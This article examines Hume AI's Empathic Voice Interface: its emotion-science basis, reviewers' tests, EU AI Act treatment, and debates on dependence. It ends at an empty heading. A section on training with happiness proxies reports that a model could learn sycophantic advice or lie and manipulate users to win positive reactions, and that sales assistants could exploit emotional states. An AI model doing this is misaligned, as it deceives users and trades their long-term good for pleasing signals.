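# Alan Cowen and Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface: claims, launch and reception

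## What Alan Cowen means by measuring emotion in a voice

Hume AI, founded in 2021 by the psychologist Alan Cowen, makes software for analyzing how people express emotion. In March 2024 it launched the Empathic Voice Interface (EVI), a conversational product that scores the emotional expression in a user's voice and uses the scores to shape the words and tone of its reply. Whether EVI measures emotion depends on what the scores refer to, a question Cowen had studied for years before the product existed.

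Cowen earned his doctorate in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019 under Dacher Keltner, who co-authored much of his later work. He was a scientist at Google before he started Hume, which had ten employees and $5 million in new funding when VentureBeat covered its emergence from stealth. Cowen told the site that when he entered the field, most people in it were studying a handful of posed expressions in the laboratory, and that he wanted to use data science to learn how people express emotion outside it. He also founded the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit that writes ethical guidelines for empathic AI. He left for Google DeepMind in January 2026, so Hume's later publications represent the company's views rather than his.

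Prosody matters most here. It is the tune, rhythm and timbre of an utterance, as distinct from its words. A listener uses it to tell whether "fine" ends an argument or accepts an invitation. In *About the Science*, part of its developer documentation, Hume AI calls laughs, sighs and gasps "vocal bursts" and gives them their own model because their acoustics differ from those of speech.

### How semantic space theory counts emotions

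Cowen's account of emotion, semantic space theory, began as an objection to the idea that there are six basic emotions. *Mapping the passions* (Cowen, 2019), his dissertation, traces that idea to Paul Ekman, who showed villagers in New Guinea photographs of faces in the 1960s and asked them to pick, from three, the one that fitted a short story. They picked the face Ekman expected 80 to 90 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The faces showed anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness, and Cowen says this convenient set of photographs became dogma about what the emotions are. The main rival scheme had two dimensions, valence (how pleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Cowen estimates that each scheme captures at most 30 per cent of the variation in the feelings people reliably report and the expressions they reliably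 recognise.

His alternative is to find the number by experiment. Researchers collect a large and varied set of expressions and ask many people to judge each one, often by picking from a long list of emotion words. Each recording ends up with a row of numbers, one per word. For example, 40 per cent of listeners might choose relief and 30 per cent tiredness, with the rest scattered across other words.

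Cowen then tests which differences between the rows are real. He compares the judgements of two separate groups and looks for a weighted mix of categories on which both groups' scores rise and fall together from one recording to the next. He keeps looking for further mixes, each independent of the others, until the two groups agree no better than chance. The number of mixes he has found is the number of kinds of meaning that people reliably distinguish, in the sense that a second set of judges would draw the same distinctions. This is a finding about the judges, not about the people who made the expressions.

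The last step is to make a map that places expressions with similar rows close together. Cowen finds gradients between emotions on this map, rather than the separate clusters that would appear if emotions were distinct categories. Blends matter to him in practice because they affect how experiments compare cultures. If people in one culture hear an expression as 55 per cent anger and 45 per cent sadness, and people in another hear the reverse, they nearly agree, but an experiment that allows only one word per face or voice would record them as disagreeing.

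Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, applied the approach to feelings rather than voices. They took 34 candidate emotions from theorists' lists and gathered 2,185 short videos from the web that were likely to evoke them. *What Is Complex/Emotional About Emotional Complexity?* reports that 853 participants each watched 30 clips. From the participants' reports of what they felt, Cowen and Keltner identified 27 distinct varieties of experience, with smooth transitions such as from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust.

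Another team used the same videos and found three dimensions. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, a review of methods by Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), attributes the difference mostly to the rule for when to stop counting. Two of the reviewers had run the study that found three, in which people rated their feelings on 28 continuous scales, and had kept only the dimensions that explained a good share of the variance. Cowen and Keltner kept any dimension that passed a test of statistical reliability, however little variance it added. The reviewers call both choices defensible, but hold that the 27 dimensions describe distinctions between people's concepts of emotion, while the three describe most of the variation in experience. They are judging their own work, though the point about the stopping rule doesn't depend on that. For Hume's purposes, concepts may even be the right thing to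 count, since the software has to guess which word a listener would choose.

The study closest to the product appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. Cowen, Keltner and three colleagues had listeners in the United States and India judge 2,519 speech samples recorded by 100 actors from five cultures. The words stayed constant, so only the delivery varied. Listeners in both countries made at least 12 of the same distinctions between emotions. Because the speakers were acting, the result concerns what people hear in a performance, and their answers could not be checked against spontaneous feeling.

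Hume's prosody model has 48 outputs, four times as many as the 12 meanings found in the 2019 study. Hume AI describes the outputs as 48 dimensions of meaning that people reliably distinguish in speech, citing that study and a paper in the proceedings of the 2023 ACM Multimedia conference. The 12 were a minimum and included only meanings common to two countries, so more data could well reveal more. But the company's models for faces and for vocal bursts also have 48 main outputs each, while the studies in Cowen's dissertation found 28 varieties of emotion in faces and bodies and 24 in vocal bursts. The repeated number looks like a vocabulary shared across the models, and it is weak evidence that listeners can hear 48 separate things in a spoken sentence. *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*, the company's current science page, still gives the figure for prosody as "at least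 12".

Some of the extra labels may suit nonverbal sounds better than speech. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* reports that listeners recognised 14 positive emotions better from sounds such as laughs and sighs than from prosody. They recognised six of these emotions above chance only from the nonverbal sounds. The six included interest, tenderness and awe, which is one of Hume's prosody labels.

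### What an expression measure is

Judgements of this kind become training data. The model learns to predict the listeners' row of numbers from the recording, so that it can do the same for recordings nobody has judged. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* attributes the company's prosody model to perceptual studies with millions of participants. It calls each resulting number an expression measure, and defines it as the model's confidence that human observers would place an expression in a given category.

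Strictly speaking, Cowen claims to predict what emotion people will hear in a voice, not to measure the emotion itself. A high score for amusement means that listeners would probably hear amusement, though the speaker may not be amused at all. Hume AI tells developers in its documentation that the scores do not represent "the presence or intensity of a specific emotion", and warns against treating the labels as "direct inferences of emotional experience". Cowen took this position before EVI existed. According to Hume AI's summary of its podcast *Episode 25 Myths About Emotion Science* (2022), he called the question of whether expressions reveal our emotions a bit of a misdirection, and the idea that engineers are building AI to "measure our emotions" a misconception.

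The company has not always made this distinction clear. Its FAQ says the scores reflect tone of voice and language, although Hume defines prosody as distinct from words, so a score may partly reflect what the user said. The FAQ also cites the 2017 video study, which was about felt emotion, as the foundational research. When Hume came out of stealth, Cowen told VentureBeat that it held more than 900,000 audio recordings from over 25,000 people, with labels drawn from the speakers' own reports of their emotional experience. A model trained on those labels estimates what speakers say they feel, while one trained on listeners' judgments estimates the impression a voice gives. Either could be useful, but their scores measure different things.

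### The quarrel over faces, and how much of it carries over to voices

The best-known scientific objection to emotion-reading software concerns the face. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions among infants, adults in industrial and remote societies, and people blind from birth. It examined reliability, meaning whether people scowl when angry, and specificity, meaning whether they scowl only when angry. People make the expected faces more often than chance, but reliability was weak and evidence for specificity was missing almost everywhere. A scowl can go with concentration or confusion, and an angry person may smile. Barrett and colleagues concluded that these facial expressions are not "fingerprints" of emotional states, and that companies selling emotion detection are actually detecting facial movements.

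Cowen replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019), which shares its title and central argument with his dissertation. He accepts much of the evidence but disputes the step from "six stereotyped faces are poor guides" to "expressions are poor guides". The dissertation gives his reasons. People appraise the same event differently, so an insult that leaves one person angry may leave another embarrassed, and their different faces are not evidence against a link between expression and feeling. One emotion can have many expressions, spread over the face, voice and posture. Many states are also blends, which a test with six categories will score as failures.

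These are fair points about past experiments, but if a predicted expression fails to appear, Cowen can suggest that the person showed the emotion in some other way, felt a different one, or felt a mixture. Those explanations are hard to refute without a prediction made in advance. Cowen and his collaborators have since tried to supply such predictions. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 study, they collected 45,231 recordings of people's facial reactions to evocative videos and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that tracked differences in reported experience. The link held for averages, but individuals differed widely, which matters for a voice product because it responds to one person at a time.

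Barrett and colleagues had anticipated the appeal to a longer list of emotions, and argued that studies of other categories face the same critique if they use similar methods. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* provides some support for their view. The researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios across 13 emotion categories, and found that only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific facial expressions. But still photographs leave out most of what Cowen thinks carries the meaning.

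The 2019 review did not assess voices, so none of these percentages transfers to them, but its criticisms of method do. Studies of vocal emotion also rely on actors and on word lists supplied by the experimenter, and Barrett and colleagues point out that matching tasks of this sort can produce agreement even about invented emotions with invented expressions. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, including Barrett, tested voices directly in *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (2014). They played Western vocal sounds to Himba listeners in north-western Namibia and let them answer in their own words. The listeners did not volunteer the expected emotion terms. This is some evidence against universal claims about the voice, but it conflicts less with the prosody study, whose judges were English speakers in two countries.

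In *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, the introduction to a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions B*, Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) draw on a synthesis of 49 neuroscience articles and describe expression and experience as at least partly dissociable. People regulate what they show, so an expression is not a direct readout of an inner state. They also observe that research has mostly studied how people perceive expressions and neglected how people produce them, and that neither can substitute for the other. Prosody is one of their examples. Some patients with damage to the right frontal operculum lose spontaneous emotional prosody but still understand it in others, while damage further back in the brain can impair understanding and spare spontaneous prosody. Disa Sauter is an author of both this paper and Cowen's 2019 reply, so it is hard to attribute the conclusion to his opponents.

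### Whether the distinction answers the objection

*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) separates three questions that research on faces tends to conflate: how people produce expressions, how accurately others read the emotion behind them, and how others respond to the outward appearance, whatever the person feels. Hume's expression measures, as its documentation defines them, address only the third question. Barrett's review is mainly about the first two. On paper, then, the distinction meets the objection by giving up the disputed claim. Barrett and colleagues even recommend that researchers say "agreement" instead of "accuracy", and Hume says it predicts agreement among listeners.

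Few people want the narrower claim for its own sake. A company that monitors support calls wants to know whether the customer *is* frustrated. Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals*, published after Cowen left, defines emotional meaning by what listeners perceive, but also holds that trained listeners can predict "a remarkable amount about a speaker's state" from prosody alone. Its example is a customer "about to churn". The claim about a speaker's state may be true, but it relies on the inference from expression to feeling that the documentation tells developers not to make, and it needs separate evidence from speakers rather than listeners.

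The best defense of Cowen is that people don't have direct access to their friends' feelings either, and they manage. In *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy thesis from Leiden, Prégent (2026) argues that people coordinate with one another by using expressions as sources of information that are generally reliable but open to correction. A friend who hears strain in a voice can ask about it and learn that it's only a cold. Prégent worries that emotion-recognition systems treat the same expressions as diagnostic data about inner states. By that standard, much depends on what a system does with its scores. A voice assistant that slows down and asks a question leaves much more room for correction than a dashboard that logs "frustration: 0.7" against a caller's name.

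Defining the right answer as whatever listeners hear also means that their mistakes count as correct. VentureBeat gives the example of a native French speaker who hesitates over a word while taking a survey in English. If the speaker was only looking for the English word but most listeners hear doubt in the pause, a high score for doubt is still accurate by Hume's definition, and further training on listeners' judgements would not lower it.

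## The first Empathic Voice Interface and tests of what it could hear

On 27 March 2024, Hume launched EVI with a public demo and announced $50 million in new funding. The Swedish firm EQT Ventures led the round. Hume AI's *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* lists the other investors, including Union Square Ventures, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and the venture arms of Comcast and LG. Forbes reported that the deal valued the company at $219 million.

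People could talk to the demo without signing up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hume AI raises $50M after building the most realistic generative AI chat* (2024). The previous September, Hume had begun offering a beta version to a waiting list of more than 2,000 companies and research organisations. The application programming interface (API), which let developers build EVI into their own products, followed on 18 April.

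Hume promised developers a single connection for transcription, a language model and text-to-speech. It said EVI would use tone of voice to work out when a user had finished speaking, stop talking if the user interrupted, fit its words and delivery to the user's expression, and improve by learning from people's reactions. Hume AI (2024) also promised in its press release that replies would begin less than 700 milliseconds after the user stopped speaking.

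### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a customer says, in a flat, tired voice, "I've been waiting an hour." The app streams the sound to Hume over an open two-way connection. The system transcribes the words, and the prosody model scores how the customer says them. According to Hume AI's *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* (2024), new scores keep arriving while the customer talks.

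The system also has to detect whether the customer has finished. A simple voice assistant waits for a silence of fixed length, but a short wait cuts people off when they pause to think and a long one delays every reply. Tone helps because people usually sound different when they mean to go on. English speakers tend to let the pitch fall and draw out the last syllable when they finish a statement, but hold the pitch up when they stop partway, as in "I've been waiting an hour, and". Software that picks up such cues can reply quickly after a finished sentence and wait longer after an unfinished one. Hume AI called detecting the end of a turn the true bottleneck in replying fast without interrupting. It described its method as state of the art but gave no error rate in the launch post or the API announcement.

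The words and scores then went to what Hume called an "empathic large language model". It generated text from the expression scores as well as the words, whereas an ordinary large language model uses text alone, so it could answer the same complaint differently depending on whether the speaker sounded tired or cheerful. It also chose a tone for the reply, such as apologetic for a frustrated user or sympathetic for a sad one, and text-to-speech software spoke the reply in that tone.

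In April 2024, Hume's model always generated the first response, but developers could have any model from OpenAI or Anthropic write the longer ones. They could also connect their own server and decide every word. The demo used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for its text, according to The Decoder's *Hume AI's Empathic Voice Interface brings the charming AI from "Her" closer to reality*. Hume probably split the work this way for speed, since its own model could start talking while a slower one was still generating text.

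In its FAQ, which covers later versions, Hume AI says it converts the expression measures into text and sends them to an outside model with the transcript. The outside model then returns words for Hume's model to perform. The 2024 announcement does not mention the conversion to text, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, two of the models that Forbes named, could not process audio, so tone could have reached them only as text. The later versions differ more from the first EVI in how they produced the voice. They used one speech-language model for both words and voice, whereas Forbes described a language model and a text-to-speech model in 2024.

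With this design, it's hard to tell how much the user's tone contributed to a good reply, because an outside model that received only the transcript could also be polite, funny or kind.

### What reviewers found

Cowen demonstrated EVI to Forbes by putting on a dejected expression and saying that his dog had died that morning. EVI offered condolences in a somewhat sympathetic voice. Forbes then tried the same sentence on ChatGPT Plus and got a nearly identical answer. The sentence is sad however one says it, so the demonstration could not show that EVI had detected anything in Cowen's voice.

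Duller sentences were a better test of the scores. When Forbes asked what to eat for lunch, EVI detected boredom and five other expressions, including interest and determination. Forbes counted this as an error. The writer Dan Tynan described a similar result in The Tynan Files' *Hume’s empathic AI is another ‘Holy Sh\*t!’ moment for humanity*. Within ten seconds EVI had labelled him determined, angry, contemptuous, excited, interested, concentrating and contemplative. He couldn't say whether it was wrong. Blends are normal in Cowen's theory, so a mixture isn't necessarily an error, but a list that broad is very hard to get wrong. Checking the labels would have required other listeners, which neither reviewer had.

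Ryan Morrison reported the most striking result in Tom's Guide's *I just had a conversation with an empathic AI chatbot*. He asked whether EVI could tell if he'd had breakfast. It replied that his tone was "peckish and determined", so he had probably skipped it. He had drunk only coffee. VentureBeat's *Is AI's next leap understanding emotion?* (2024) reproduces a list of 53 emotions from Hume's website, which is longer than the prosody model's list. It includes determination but has no label for hunger. The language model probably added "peckish", and a guess about breakfast has a fair chance of being right. Morrison thought the emotional analysis was better than any he had tried, but called its accuracy "unclear".

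Tynan also left his microphone on while he was writing, and swore. EVI said that someone was "a bit worked up" and apologised in case it had contributed to his frustration. Tynan told his readers that swearing is his love language. The words alone could have prompted EVI's reply too. When he asked how EVI knew his mood, it said that it listened to how he spoke, including how loudly and how fast, and worked out his "underlying emotional state" from that. A language model's account of itself is poor evidence of how it works, but the product gave this explanation to a member of the public, and it contradicts Hume's advice to developers that the scores don't reveal what a speaker feels.

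Reviewers agreed more about the conversation than about the scores. Morrison found it more natural and creepier than any other he'd had with a voicebot. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, praised its "incredible latency" in a post that VentureBeat quoted. But Morrison noticed a delay, and Tynan ran into lags and garbled words, which he blamed on crowded servers.

### A hostile "I love you"

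In 2024, a Guardian reporter tested EVI with a sentence whose words and tone conflicted, scowling and saying "I love you" in a hostile voice. EVI scored the sentence 1 for love, 0.642 for adoration and 0.601 for romance.

Each emotion is scored separately from 0 to 1. These scores add up to 2.243, so they can't be shares of a feeling. Hume defines a score as the model's confidence that listeners would hear that emotion. That confidence was at its maximum for love and fairly high for adoration and romance. All three can be high at once, because a person who hears love in a voice may well hear adoration too.

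Read this way, the scores are a prediction that someone could test by playing the recording to a group of people. If most of them heard contempt, the scores were wrong by Hume's own standard, even allowing for the distinction between expression and feeling. The reporter was only one listener and knew what the voice was supposed to convey. The acting may also have been poor. EVI had a microphone but no camera, so the scowl could affect the scores only by changing the voice.

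Even so, the words probably outweighed the tone, since all three labels fit the sentence's wording but not its delivery. Hume AI acknowledges that its scores reflect language as well as voice. The 2019 speech study could not have exposed the problem, because Cowen and his colleagues kept the words constant. The shortness of the sentence may have contributed, since Hume warns that scores for single words depend heavily on context and are more stable over whole sentences. A better test would combine several sentences with several deliveries. If "I love you" scored near 1 for love in a warm, a bored and a hostile voice, while a neutral sentence in the same hostile voice scored high for anger, then the words were overriding the tone.

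Cowen told the Guardian that the model has trouble with situations it hasn't encountered before, and that it had probably never heard anyone say "I love you" like that. This is plausible for software that learns from examples, but it concedes a significant limitation. Listeners learn most from tone when it contradicts the words, as in sarcasm. A model that needs examples of each combination of words and tone will be weakest in those cases, though it may handle common ones, such as a flat "great".

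### The objection to numbers

Andrew McStay, who chairs a group writing a technical standard on emulated empathy for the engineering body IEEE, and Edward Kang of New York University both objected in the Guardian to labelling emotions with numbers. The most literal form of this objection doesn't hold, because a score of 0.642 for adoration is a degree of confidence, not an amount of adoration, and confidence can reasonably be expressed as a number.

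The definition is less help with the question of whose ratings the scores are based on, since listeners from different places may disagree. Cowen told Forbes that Hume had data from more than a million participants in 30 countries, less than 30 per cent of them white. He said this helped the model learn cultural differences and be "explicitly unbiased". Forbes wrote that studies had found biased results even from models with diverse training data. Also, if two groups hear the same voice differently, a single score for "what listeners hear" has to favour one group or fall between them.

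McStay and Bakir raise a different objection in a guest post about Hume's collaboration with Anthropic. It concerns "reverse inference", working back from outward signals to a person's emotional state. They consider this most troubling at work, in schools and in policing, where it can affect decisions about people. They credit Hume with being more precise than older emotion-recognition companies and with admitting the field's limitations, but they maintain that it still infers emotions this way.

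On paper, Hume doesn't claim that a voice reveals what a person feels, but EVI apologises to people who sound frustrated, which makes sense only if a frustrated voice is some sign of a frustrated person. A needless apology does very little harm, so the objection that voices are an unreliable guide to feelings seems weak against EVI as a conversational partner. It is much stronger against some of the company's other products. In *Emotional intelligence for any application*, Hume AI suggested using its measurement tools to analyse call centres, coach sales staff and detect boredom in education.

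McStay and Bakir also distinguish "weak empathy", the ability to sense people's emotional states and respond to them, from "strong empathy", which involves sharing feelings and taking moral responsibility. They fear that people will mistake a machine with the weak kind for one with the strong kind. More accurate scores would not reduce that risk, and might make the imitation more convincing.

### How EU law separates an expression from an emotion

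The European Union's AI Act is strictest about inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, two of the places that worry McStay and Bakir. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that do this, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Lawmakers justified the ban partly on the grounds that such systems have limited reliability and lack specificity, the same weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues had found in inferences from faces.

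The Act does treat expressions differently from emotions. One of the explanatory recitals before its articles exempts the "mere detection" of obvious expressions, such as a smile, a raised voice or a whisper, unless the system uses them to identify or infer emotions. In 2024 the Guardian saw this as a loophole. A call-centre manager could arguably discipline an employee because software found that they sounded grumpy, as long as nobody concluded that they were grumpy.

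The text gave that reading some support, but the European Commission largely rejected it in guidelines published in February 2025. The Commission counts concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling. It adds that calling an emotion an attitude does not avoid the ban, which covers a system that finds that someone "is showing for example an angry attitude". Sounding grumpy is very close to that. The Commission's examples of prohibited practices also include a call centre using voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The guidelines are not binding and a court could disagree, but an employer would be unwise to rely on the loophole the Guardian described.

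Hume's definition of its scores would probably not help such an employer either. Even if a score only predicts what listeners would say, the label "anger" names an emotion, whereas "raised voice" only describes a sound. The Commission's description of inference includes machine learning systems that learn from data how to detect emotions, which fits the prosody model well. The ban does not cover software that judges emotion from written text alone, because such software uses no biometric data (data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics), but EVI analysed the voice itself.

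Whether the ban applies depends largely on whose voice is being analysed. It doesn't stop a call centre from tracking anger in its customers. The centre may also use emotion recognition to train its staff, provided that the results aren't shared with human resources and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. Forbes reported that Lawyer.com, an online directory of attorneys, used Hume's technology to measure the quality of its customer-service calls and train its agents. A European company doing the same would have to keep the agents' emotion scores out of their appraisals. A person may study a language at home with an app that recognises emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

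The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that can also detect mood. An employer who used EVI to answer staff questions could argue that its main purpose was conversation.

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban counts as high-risk, which makes it subject to certain duties. This category covers systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Cowen had described his product in similar terms when he told VentureBeat that emotional intelligence "includes the ability to infer intentions and preferences from behavior". The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them for this category to 2 December 2027 because, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on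 AI*, the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

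## EVI 2 and the debate over attachment and manipulation

Hume released EVI 2 in September 2024. The first EVI worked through text, but EVI 2 took in and produced audio. According to VentureBeat, it converted sound directly into tokens, the units that a language model processes. Such a model learns to predict the next piece of speech, much as an ordinary language model predicts the next word, so it also learns how a speaker's tone tends to depend on the other person's. "If you whisper to it, it'll whisper back," Cowen said of this kind of training in an October 2025 podcast interview, published as TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 843 transcript* (2025). The transcript is machine-generated, so his exact words may differ slightly.

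EVI 2 took 500 to 800 milliseconds to reply on average, 40 per cent less than its predecessor, so the first EVI must have averaged roughly 830 to 1,330 milliseconds. That is slower than the 700 milliseconds Hume had promised at launch, unless the company measured the two differently, and it fits the delays reviewers noticed. The price fell from 10.2 to 7.2 cents a minute. Developers could still use an outside model such as GPT-4o to write the replies, but they then lost some of the benefit of a single model.

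Developers could not have EVI 2 imitate a speaker from a recording, but they could adjust Hume's own voices along scales such as pitch, nasality and gender. In *Introducing EVI 2, our new foundational AI voice model*, Cowen wrote that the model was deliberately incapable of cloning voices "without modifications to its code" because cloning "has unique risks". He told VentureBeat that Hume could clone voices with the model, but that the risk was high and the benefits "often unclear". These statements are compatible because customers used the model through Hume's app and API and could not change its code. The safeguard therefore depended on Hume's choice to keep it. The company later introduced cloning because many people with legitimate uses had asked for it, as Cowen explained in Tom's Guide's *AI voice cloning is exploding*.

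Ryan Morrison, who had found the first EVI both natural and creepy, tested EVI 2 for Tom's Guide in *I just had a conversation with Hume's new AI voice assistant*. He thought it was more natural than OpenAI's Advanced Voice, though slightly slower and worse at laughing. At one point he was distracted enough to forget that it wasn't human. He also connected it to ChatGPT's voice mode, and the two chatted about recipes and hobbies. VentureBeat mentioned online recordings of other conversations between voice models that ended in "tortured screaming". Cowen replied that such faults were real but that Hume was very good at removing them with the right data.

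Tech Brew's *This startup wants to make LLMs more emotive* (2025) was less favorable, comparing the experience to small talk with an overly emotive stranger. EVI 2 opened with "Well, hello there! I'm so glad you reached out", which the screen labelled as a mixture of interest, joy and contentment.

### Learning from signs of happiness

Companies usually train chatbots on written instructions and on people's ratings of the chatbots' replies. In Hume AI's March 2024 launch announcement, Cowen called both superficial and error-prone, and proposed AI that "learns directly from proxies of human happiness". A laugh or a satisfied tone would be such a proxy.

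Cowen had explained the idea two years earlier, in thoughtbot's *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (2022), using the example of a household robot told to make the most delicious healthy meal it can from whatever is in the kitchen. The robot finds the cat there and cooks it because it counts as lean meat. Nobody thinks to forbid this in advance, but a robot that had learned from its owner's everyday emotional behaviour that the cat made them happy would have had a reason not to do it.

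The story is a good argument for using emotional signals as evidence of what people value, but a weaker one for maximising those signals. The robot needs to account for the cat's importance, and it can do so without being rewarded each time it makes someone smile.

It is unclear how much of this EVI ever did. The launch announcement listed learning from users' reactions among its features. Six months later, in the EVI 2 post, Cowen described automatic optimisation for each user's preferences as ongoing research. An early version may have existed in March, but the advertised feature sounds very much like what he was still working on in September. In October 2025 he told TWiT that Hume trained its models to "prefer to do things that evoke positive responses". That describes training at Hume, which is a smaller claim than saying the product improves itself with every new person it talks to.

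Hume had written that it trained EVI to optimise for "positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction". In *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* (2024), the software developer Nicole Tietz-Sokolskaya pointed out that positive expressions are different from good outcomes, and that a language model might lie or manipulate people to get those expressions, which an expressive voice could help it do.

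Suppose a woman tells a voice assistant that she has quarrelled with her sister and is thinking of skipping the family lunch on Sunday. If the assistant answers that she deserves a quiet weekend and can talk to it whenever she likes, her voice brightens and the software scores her satisfaction at 0.8. If it suggests that she ring her sister before deciding, she sighs and the score is 0.3. Training on these scores makes the assistant more likely to give the first answer.

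Suppose someone asks her three weeks later how content she is, again on a scale from 0 to 1. If she got the first answer, she missed the lunch, still isn't speaking to her sister, and says 0.4. If she got the second, she and her sister have made up, and she says 0.7. A developer who added the two scores would still prefer the first answer, by 1.2 to 1.0. The second answer scores higher only if the later score counts for more than about 1.7 times as much as the immediate one.

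The later score probably should count for that much, since what happens over three weeks matters more than one sigh. But it is also much harder to learn from. Many other things happen in three weeks, so working out what the assistant contributed takes a large number of users, randomly assigned to different versions of it, while the immediate score arrives with every sentence. And if the first answer leaves the woman lonelier, she may talk to the assistant more often and supply more of the pleased reactions that taught it to answer that way.

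Cowen accepts much of this. When TWiT's host suggested that training AI to please people causes sycophancy, Cowen blamed "optimizing for signals that are too shallow" and said Hume was trying to add depth. Asked whether that would fix the problem, he answered, "That's the hope, right?" He proposes training on long-term well-being, which he admitted is hard to measure. As a substitute, Hume has other people listen to conversations, with permission, and judge whether each was good for the user. He said people are fairly good at this and usually react badly if they hear someone falling in love with a bot.

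Listeners would probably notice what was wrong with the advice to stay at home. But their judgments are human ratings, which Cowen wanted to get away from in 2024. The listeners answer a better question than "which reply do you prefer?", so the method may still be an improvement, but it is much closer to ordinary practice than Hume suggested in its launch announcement.

### The fears about attachment

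When a receptionist says "I'm so glad you reached out," people mostly hear a polite formula. The phrase is easier to take literally in a warm voice that responds to the listener's mood. The first EVI's interface also scored EVI's own voice, and Tietz-Sokolskaya noticed that it displayed contempt whenever the conversation turned to pronouns. A product manager at Hume could not reproduce this, but explained that EVI predicts the tone a human might use for similar words. By that explanation, EVI was predicting how people talk and did not feel contempt.

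Cowen doesn't dispute that. He told TWiT that giving language models emotions would be "really bad", and that a model acting like a sad human probably feels no sadness. He admitted that this acting can mislead people, but hoped users would learn to treat AI characters like characters in films. Some will, but knowing the facts offers limited protection in the middle of a conversation. Morrison, for example, forgot he was talking to software while he was reviewing it for a technology site.

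*In praise of empathic AI*, an article by researchers who had previously disagreed about the value of empathy, makes a case for the comfort AI can offer. It sets aside whether AI can truly empathise and concentrates on the recipient, who may feel validated and understood either way. If that feeling is a benefit, the remaining concern is what it replaces. TWiT's host put to Cowen the argument that loneliness is useful because it drives people to seek company, so an AI that relieves it may weaken that drive. Cowen said this was one of Hume's worries and gave the same answer as on sycophancy, that an AI trained on long-term well-being would encourage people to form relationships with other humans.

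McStay and Bakir list addiction, psychological dependency and detachment from reality among the risks of machines that imitate empathy. They add "fiduciary misalignment", meaning doubt about whose interests the AI serves. McStay's IEEE group is drafting a standard, P7014.1, to deal with these risks.

Whether an empathic AI manipulates its users depends mostly on whose interests it serves. In Marketplace's *A tour of "emotionally intelligent" AI*, Ben Bland, who helped develop IEEE's ethical standards for empathic AI, said people are more likely to make unnecessary purchases in certain emotional states. Marketplace gave the example of an assistant that notices its user gets tired around three in the afternoon and mentions that Frappuccinos are half price until four. Bland also feared that a game that adapted to the player's excitement could become addictive. Randi Williams of the Algorithmic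 Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, told the Guardian that systems "tapping into the most human part of ourselves" carry a high risk of manipulation for commercial or political gain.

Marketplace added that these scenarios presuppose a machine that can read emotional expression reliably, which McStay doubted. The objection is weaker than it looks, because an AI sales assistant could learn by trial and error that a certain flatness in the voice precedes a purchase, and exploit it without anyone knowing whether the flatness meant tiredness, sadness or a cold. Bad labels would make such a system harder to inspect, but might not reduce its sales.

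### What a trial of ChatGPT found about voice and dependence

The best experimental evidence on dependence comes from a study of ChatGPT, not EVI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. The engaging voice had instructions to be more responsive and expressive in both what it said and how it sounded.

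The table gives average daily use in each group. The other two columns show how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after the researchers adjusted for starting levels, time spent, age and gender.

| Group | Minutes a day | Loneliness (scale 1 to 4) | Emotional dependence (scale 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | 0.04 lower | 0.07 lower |
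| Engaging voice | 6.16 | 0.03 lower | 0.11 lower |

People who used the engaging voice showed the lowest dependence of the three groups. These differences are tiny, but they count against the simplest version of the fear, that a more expressive voice makes people more attached.

If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, the adjustment for time hides some of that harm. People talked to the engaging voice for about 42 per cent longer each day than others spent on text, and those who used the chatbot more, whatever their group, ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The voices' advantages also shrank with heavier use. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

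Fang and colleagues did not assign people to heavy or light use, so the link could run the other way, with people who are becoming lonely talking to a chatbot more. They also had no group without a chatbot, so the small fall in loneliness across all the groups may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those who talked about whatever they liked.

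The trial is most useful to the debate over EVI as a reason not to assume that warmth alone causes dependence. It did not test a model trained to produce signs of happiness, which was what worried Tietz-Sokolskaya. Use was also light, with the heaviest user averaging 27.65 minutes a day, and most participants had little reason to grow attached to a chatbot they were using for a study.

### Who enforces the Hume Initiative's rules

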